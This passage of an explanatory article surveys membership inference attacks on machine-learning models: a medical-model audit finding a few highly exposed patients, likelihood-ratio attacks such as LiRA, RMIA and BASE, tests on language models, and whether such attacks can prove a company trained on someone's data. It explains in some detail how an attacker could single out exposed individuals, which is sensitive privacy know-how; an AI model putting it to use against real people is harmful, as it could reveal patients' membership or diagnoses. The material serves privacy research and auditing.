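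SELENA has a subtler weakness. For each photograph, it uses only models that have not trained on it, but some of those models may have trained on a near-copy. If the near-copy has a wrong label, that label can pass into the final model. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%, and adding a near-duplicate of each raised it to 52.7%. CIFAR-10 contains a few near-duplicates with different labels, so the case is not purely artificial, but a carefully cleaned dataset might avoid it.

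At 88% and 91% accuracy, the private networks protected the canaries far better than any other defence, even though their ε was in the thousands or higher. Nobody has fully explained why, but the mathematics of private training covers the worst possible dataset and attacker, and natural photographs are presumably far from that case. The advantage disappeared at the highest accuracy, where SELENA was more accurate and less exposed than the private network tuned for 92%. Feldman's theory suggests that some of this leakage may be unavoidable, since correctly classifying the rarest test photographs may require memorising similar training photographs.

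### An audit of medical models, patient by patient

Planted photographs cannot show how many real people are at risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) audited models trained on seven clinical datasets. Two held chest X-rays, and the others held mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency-department records. The largest had 418,007 records from 201,213 patients.

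For each dataset, they trained 200 target models on random halves of the patients, so that each model had either all of a patient's records or none. For each record, they fitted one bell curve to the logit scores of models trained with it and another to the scores of models trained without it, then calculated an AUC from the two curves. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record as training data shows that the patient was in the training set.

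Taking the highest value slightly exaggerates the risk for patients with many records. With 100 models on each side, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The mammogram dataset has about 18 pictures per patient, so a patient whose pictures leak nothing could score about 0.57 by chance. This is far below the scores of the most exposed patients.

Every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, although the aggregate ROC curves were close to random guessing. The models had about 1.5 million parameters each, and the researchers had taken steps to prevent overfitting. Larger models exposed many more people. On the skin photographs, the share with an AUC of at least 0.95 was:

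| Model | Share with an AUC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Small image network (WRN-28-2) | 0 |
| Larger image network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

The last model also diagnosed skin conditions much better than the image networks. Besides being larger than them, it had first been trained on over 14 million natural images, and its input images were larger than the other transformer's. To save computing time, Knolle and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for the small network, so the larger models may have leaked more than well-tuned ones would. On one of the chest X-ray datasets, exposure also rose with model size but was lower overall. The transformers there were worse at diagnosis than the image networks, so patients bore a greater risk for no medical benefit.

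Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or higher near-perfect, which is a weaker standard than the 99.9% TPR of the most exposed CIFAR-10 photograph. If the two bell curves are equally wide, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of only about 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. That TPR is still over 200 times the FPR, so a positive result for such a patient is strong evidence of membership.

#### Which patients?

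Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency records, Black patients appeared among the most exposed 31% more often than expected, patients with cancer 18% more often, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, 126% more often. In the mammograms, findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, although the model predicted only breast density and was not given the findings. Extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common.

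These figures are relative. Only about 2.3% of the Medicaid patients' records were in the top 1%. Most of the heavily over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with risk. Rarity explains some of the difference, as the long-tail theory suggests, but other causes probably contribute.

Knowing that someone is in the emergency-department dataset reveals a visit to one hospital. Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, told Ntumba of Imperial College London that an attack on a model trained only on cancer patients could reveal a diagnosis.

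#### Protecting patients with several records

Differentially private training lowered the risk, and smaller values of ε lowered it further. In most tests, no patient's AUC exceeded the limit implied by the guarantee, but at an ε of 1 some patients' did. The guarantee covered single records, but a patient with 18 mammograms influences the model 18 times. Knolle and colleagues instead recommend a guarantee for each patient, which limits the combined influence of all their records.

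They are optimistic that private training can now come close to ordinary accuracy. Feldman and Zhang's results suggest checking accuracy separately for rare groups, because the patients whose records are most exposed may also be those whose diagnoses depend most on memorisation. Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted tools for differentially private training.

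### Can an attacker find the exposed people?

Knolle and colleagues could identify the vulnerable patients because they trained the 200 target models themselves. An outside attacker has only one target model, but with enough shadow models can still work out which patients are vulnerable.

Suppose an attacker has the records of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, and that 1% of all the records have a *d* of 2.5 while training leaves no trace of the others. Testing everyone at an FPR of 0.1% per record flags about 11 members and 99 non-members, a precision of 10%. But the attacker can train shadow models with and without each record, and test only the 1,000 records whose IN and OUT curves are far apart. Ten of these are members. Testing them at the same FPR flags about ten members and one non-member, a precision of about 91%.

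Online LiRA automatically selects the more exposed records, because its likelihood ratio stays near 1 for records that training barely affects. Offline LiRA cannot do this. Someone attacking a single person can also check in advance whether the attack is likely to work. For most people it won't be, and the attacker will learn little from the model.

The onion effect makes this check less reliable. Whether Maya's record stands out depends on whether the target's training set contains other customers like her, and the attacker does not know that. An attacker who trains shadow models on a different population may therefore pick the wrong people.

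Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models using far fewer resources. Each model was trained on data from one hospital, and the attack used a single ready-made model from a third source for comparison. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. For each target, the members came from the hospital that supplied its training data and the non-members came from the other hospital, so the attack may partly have recognised a hospital's style of X-ray rather than individual patients. The test also measured only aggregate success, so it does not show whether such a low-resource attack succeeds against the most exposed patients.

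The attacker may not need the complete record. On the emergency data, Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of the 64 features, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack weakened, but it still had high AUCs for some patients. The same was true for ECGs when the attacker had only one of the 12 signals. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that membership inference is far more worrying when it works with much less information about the person.

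An attacker may even be able to use a different record from the same patient to infer that the patient's data was in the training set. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions on that patient's later records, including some from after the patient's health had changed. The paper's main concern is that such a model may misdiagnose the people who contributed their data, even without an attacker.

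## Can the attacks be made cheaper, and do they work on large language models?

LiRA works best with hundreds of shadow models, which is practical for a CIFAR-10 network that trains in six minutes. Sharing variance estimates between records reduces the number needed to about 16, but training even one copy of a large language model usually exceeds a research budget. Researchers have therefore designed attacks that need one or two shadow models, or none.

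### Quantile regression

Bertran and colleagues proposed an attack in 2023 that trains no copies of the target. The attacker queries the target with many records from outside its training data, then trains a regression model on the resulting scores. For an FPR of 1%, the regression model predicts from a record's features the score that only 1% of similar non-members exceed. The attacker flags a record if the target's actual score for it is higher.

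Each record gets its own threshold, as in LiRA, but the threshold comes from similar records rather than from other models' outputs on the same record. An unusual record has few similar records from which to set its threshold. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) add in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* that the attacker must train several regression models to tune the attack and a separate one for each false positive rate. An attacker who has the compute to train shadow models also has no way to use them in this attack.

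### RMIA

Zarifzadeh and colleagues propose the Robust Membership Inference Attack, or RMIA. LiRA compares models trained with a record to models trained without it. RMIA splits the second group into many cases, in each of which a random record *z* from the population took the place of the tested record *x*. For each *z*, the attacker estimates how much likelier the target model θ would be with *x* in the training set than with *z*:

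$$\text{LR}(x, z) = \frac{\Pr(\theta \mid x)}{\Pr(\theta \mid z)} = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta) / \Pr(x)}{\Pr(z \mid \theta) / \Pr(z)}$$

The second step follows from Bayes' rule. For a classifier, Pr(*x* | θ) is the probability that the target assigns to the correct class of *x*, and Pr(*x*) is the average probability that the shadow models assign to it. The membership score is the share of random records for which the ratio is at least γ, where the attacker chooses γ ≥ 1.

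Suppose the retailer's model gives Maya's true shopping style a probability of 0.93, and the shadow models give it 0.62 on average. Her record's ratio is 0.93/0.62 = 1.5. The attacker calculates the same ratio for 1,000 random customers and finds that 970 have a ratio of 1.5 or less. With γ set to 1, Maya's score is 0.97.

About 3% of non-members would score that high, so an attacker who accepts an FPR of 5% flags her as a member, but one who accepts only 1% does not. An attacker using RMIA can therefore aim for a chosen FPR directly, whereas one using online LiRA has to set the threshold using shadow models.

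The attack uses only an average for each record, so it doesn't measure how much the scores vary between models. In the offline version, the attacker averages over OUT models and scales the result up to estimate what IN models would give.

The table shows Zarifzadeh and colleagues' results, with the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Attack | Shadow models | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: TPR | ImageNet: AUC | ImageNet: TPR |
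|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 0 | 0.61 | 0.08% | 0.83 | 0.26% | 0.71 | 0.06% |
| LiRA, offline | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48% | 0.69 | 0.54% | 0.59 | 0.01% |
| RMIA, offline | 1 | 0.69 | 1.19% | 0.87 | 2.06% | 0.72 | 0.06% |
| LiRA, online | 4 | 0.67 | 1.38% | 0.88 | 3.64% | 0.71 | 0.01% |
| RMIA, offline | 4 | 0.71 | 2.91% | 0.90 | 7.05% | 0.75 | 0.45% |
| LiRA, online | 254 | 0.72 | 3.39% | 0.91 | 10.85% | – | – |
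| RMIA, online | 254 | 0.72 | 4.31% | 0.91 | 11.35% | – | – |

With one shadow model, RMIA reaches nearly the same AUC as with 254, though it identifies far fewer members at a low FPR. It also handled shadow-model data from a different source better than LiRA did. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original LiRA code, but offline LiRA did much worse in their tests than in Carlini and colleagues' paper. They point to the same discrepancy in two earlier papers, one of which Shokri co-wrote. If Carlini and colleagues' figures are right, the comparison with offline LiRA overstates RMIA's advantage.

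Zarifzadeh and colleagues conclude that RMIA beats LiRA at any computing budget. But with 254 models, the differences on the two CIFAR datasets are about as large as the variation between target models, and later studies mostly find that LiRA performs better. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, newer attacks such as RMIA do not outperform LiRA once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. They cite a study in which LiRA found substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at an FPR of 0.1%, including nearly all the ones RMIA found.

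### One family of attacks

Brännvall explains why the best attack depends on the budget. He shows that LiRA, RMIA and a third attack, BASE, are all likelihood-ratio tests that differ in how much they estimate about each record. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* introduced BASE, which scores a record by

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{\text{average of } p \text{ over the shadow models}}$$

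where *p* is the probability of the correct class. This is the logarithm of the ratio that came to 1.5 for Maya. RMIA counts how many random records have a smaller ratio, and a record with a larger ratio can never get a lower count. For any one target, BASE and RMIA therefore rank records in the same order, apart from ties. The random records only turn the ratio into a percentile.

Brännvall arranges the attacks in a hierarchy:

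| Attack | What it estimates for each record |
|---|---|
| BASE1 (equivalent to RMIA and BASE) | One typical score, from IN and OUT models together |
| BASE2 | An IN mean and an OUT mean, with one variance for all records |
| BASE3 | An IN mean, an OUT mean and one variance |
| BASE4 (LiRA with many models) | An IN mean, an OUT mean and a variance for each |

Attacks that estimate more quantities capture more of the signal but need more data. Brännvall tested this on 12 combinations of dataset and network, six with image data and six with tabular data. With eight shadow models, the simpler attacks had higher TPRs at low FPRs in all 12. With 254, the more complex attacks had the higher TPRs in all 12. The order switched at roughly 32 to 64 shadow models.

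His own attack, BaVarIA, replaces LiRA's abrupt switch between shared and separate variances with a gradual one. With 64 models, it beat online LiRA in all 12 tests, but only raised the average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 26.6% to 27.2%. Offline, it won ten tests, all but the two on CIFAR-10, and raised the average from 21.6% to 24.6%, because it uses an estimate of the missing IN curve.

Brännvall also checked LiRA's assumption that scores follow a bell curve. On one CIFAR-10 network, a standard test rejected the assumption for about 6% of records, close to the 5% expected by chance. On one CIFAR-100 network, it rejected 74% of the IN distributions, but the attacks that assume a bell curve still performed best there. He did not test language models or shadow models trained on a different kind of data.

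Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, revise RMIA's score instead. An attacker who compares a record with 1,000 random ones can only get 1,001 different scores, so many records tie at the top, where a cautious attacker needs to separate them. Their attack, InfoRMIA, replaces the count with a continuous quantity:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta)}{\Pr(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid \theta)\big)$$

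The second term measures how much the target's probabilities for the random records differ from the shadow models'. Tao and Shokri report that InfoRMIA consistently beats RMIA on tables, images and text with far fewer random records. But the second term does not depend on *x*, so it is the same for every record tested against one target. The rest is BASE's score, and the improvement over RMIA must come from breaking ties.

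### Early attacks on language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from those before it. When an attacker tests a document, the document's loss is usually the average loss over its tokens. That average mostly reflects how predictable the text is, as it did for the Wikipedia sentences in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

Most early attacks on large language models avoided shadow models because training them takes a lot of compute, and adjusted in other ways for how hard each text is to predict. One divided the model's loss on a document by the document's compressed file size. Another, called Min-K%, used only the least probable tokens. Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they typically took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so the two groups differed in topic and style.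 Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that classifiers with no access to the model could do better than the attacks on such data.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark on which existing attacks mostly failed against pretrained models when members and non-members came from the same source. The result left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little.

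### LiRA on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA in full. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a large web-text dataset. Each attack used 128 shadow models. An earlier version of the paper, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, gives the AUC for each model size. Every model was trained for a single pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget.

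| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA always beat chance, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More shadow models would not have changed this, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. LiRA did better than RMIA in this setting, so Hayes and colleagues used it throughout.

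The researchers had expected leakage to be about the same at every model size, because they increased the training data in proportion to the model. They do not know why leakage varied so much. When they instead trained every model on about 8.3 million documents, the TPR rose steadily with model size. Bigger models therefore leak more from the same data, but developers usually train them on more data too.

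Repeating documents during training had a larger effect. The attack's AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained with one pass over its data, and 0.744 against one trained with two passes over half as much data, which took the same amount of computation. The AUC was 0.797 against a 140-million-parameter model trained with ten passes. Large training runs commonly make only one pass.

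#### How stable are the decisions?

The AUC does not show how much the result for a single document depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues measured how likely LiRA was to identify each training document correctly across models trained with different random seeds. For many documents this was close to 50%, and the standard deviation averaged 14 percentage points. The published paper reports that many decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Changing the seed, which changes only the order of the training data, can therefore change a document's classification from "member" to "non-member".

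Longer documents and those seen late in training were easier to detect. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 713 of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores on the 140-million-parameter model were members. If only 1% of the candidates were members, about 2.4% of the documents scoring that high would be members.

Documents that were easy to detect as training data were not necessarily easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 documents and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50. For the most exposed member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens at least once.

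### One document or a dozen

Hayes and colleagues had to train their own models to know what was in the training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, instead used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released its data, training order and intermediate versions. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and repeated the institute's 50-billion-token middle stage of training with one document from each pair, chosen at random, added to the data. The institute's own run, which used the same data apart from these insertions, provided the comparison model.

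For the 4,832 pairs of new documents that the model saw once, training on a document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. Comparing the target with the institute's run gave an AUC of 0.767, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% was only 3.8%. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, 99 in 100 flagged documents would be non-members.

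No real attacker has such a good comparison model, so Banaei and colleagues also tried weaker ones:

| Comparison model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several attacks) | 0.566 | not reported |
| The public version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| The same recipe with another random seed | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

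The last column shows how many pairs an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a whole collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A collection is easier to detect than a single pair because averaging reduces the noise. The average effect for a single pair is 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging 13 pairs divides the standard deviation by √13, or about 3.6, so the effect becomes about 2.6 standard deviations.

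The attack's success on single documents varied by source. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at an FPR of 1%, but only 5.5% of full-length scientific papers. The attack also worked better on repeated documents, with a TPR of 79% for papers the model saw eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

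The evidence fades during training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of that stage of training. The later training that turns a model into an assistant removed little of what was left, about 11% of the average effect.

The experiment covers one small model and its second-to-last phase of training. Documents from the much longer first phase may be harder to detect, since far more training follows them.

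### Can an attack prove that a company used someone's data?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies would like to show that a model trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that membership inference cannot provide this proof. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To convince a judge, the owner must show that the attack would be unlikely to accuse a company that had not used the data. The attack therefore needs a known, low FPR.
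2. The relevant FPR concerns this particular document. It is the probability that the attack flags the document when the company trains without it.
3. Estimating that probability requires models trained in the same way on the same data, minus the document.
4. For a commercial model, outsiders know neither the full training data nor the exact procedure, and training such models would cost too much anyway.
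5. The substitutes that researchers have proposed do not give the same probability.

The argument depends most on premise 5, because many papers claim to have found a substitute. The most common is to run the attack on texts that are certainly non-members, such as articles published after the model's cutoff date. These differ from older articles in ways that may affect the model's outputs.

Even with better matching, the FPR measured on other non-members can be wrong for the document being tested. Suppose a model trained without the document would, by chance, have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, and would always have a loss of 1 on every other non-member. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 has a true FPR of 50% for this document, but its measured FPR on the other non-members is 0%.

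Some researchers therefore compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues reply that this gives no evidence about older texts, that stated cutoff dates may be inaccurate, and that the company may have collected a given source long before the cutoff. In that case none of the tested texts would be members, even if the company had used the owner's earlier work.

Others compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because the web has many reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require rewriting all of those for each alternative name and retraining the model.

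Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a true member. A company could show a jury these false alarms to discredit the auditor. In their view, the attacks can find groups of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot identify which record in the group the model was trained on.

#### What would count as proof?

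Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, each of which avoids training new models.

**Random canaries.** The owner hides a random string in a document before publishing it, such as a nine-digit number in the page's code. Later, the owner ranks all the possible strings by the model's loss. If the model never saw the string, the string's rank is a matter of luck, because at most *k* strings can hold the top *k* places. The chance of a top-*k* rank is then

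$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where |𝒳| is the number of possible strings. With a billion possible numbers, a place in the top 1,000 would happen by luck at most once in a million times. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it.

The owner of a text can watermark it by using a secret random key to nudge the choice of words. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preferences, which the owner can detect with a statistical test. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which detection succeeded when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

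In verbatim extraction, the data owner shows that a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage. If the prompt has a vast number of plausible continuations, the model is very unlikely to produce that passage by chance. The exact probability is hard to calculate because nobody can count the plausible continuations, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as practically zero.

Canaries and watermarks only help owners who added them to their data before publishing it. Owners of unmarked data that is already online can only try extraction, which failed in Hayes and colleagues' tests even on documents that LiRA had correctly identified.

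Zhang and colleagues accept some uses of membership inference. A model's owner can measure the false positive rate by training with and without a record, which an outsider cannot do. An extraction attack that uses membership inference to pick candidates doesn't require the exact rate, because someone checks the candidates afterwards.

#### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, accept that proof for a single document is out of reach. They aim instead to produce a list of documents in which the share of false identifications stays below a chosen limit:

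1. Give each candidate document a *p*-value, which is roughly the share of known non-members that look at least as much like members as it does.
2. Estimate how many of the candidates are members, and reduce the *p*-values accordingly.
3. Choose the longest list for which the expected number of false alarms is within the limit.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidates have an adjusted *p*-value of 0.002 or less. Chance alone would produce about two such values, so about 5% of the 40 should be false identifications. In a test on Wikipedia articles with the limit on this share set at 5%, the actual share was 4.9%, against 13.1% for an earlier method.

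The guarantee assumes that the known non-members come from the same distribution as the non-members among the candidates, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues reject. Liu and colleagues suggest using texts from after the cutoff date as the known non-members. This works in the Wikipedia benchmark because all of its non-members are recent articles, but in a lawsuit the non-members among the candidates would be older articles that the company happened not to use.

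Banaei and colleagues applied a similar procedure, without the adjustment in step 2, to their matched documents, where the assumption is much more plausible. With a 5% limit, the plain comparison with the institute's run flagged no members, even when half of the candidates were members. An improved score that allows for the noise in each document flagged 54 of 4,832.

Their results also qualify the fourth premise. When a developer publishes its full recipe and data, an outsider with enough money can train a close substitute for the missing model. A substitute trained with a different random seed did nearly as well as the exact model. Secrecy and cost are the obstacles to doing this for commercial models.

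A collection of documents gives stronger evidence, but only if the non-members are well matched. In the OLMo experiment, training on scientific papers also raised the log probability of papers left out of training, by 0.042 per token. Training on a paper itself added only 0.023 more. An auditor who compared a publisher's papers with non-members from another field would therefore mostly measure the effect of training on similar papers, and testing more papers would not remove this error.
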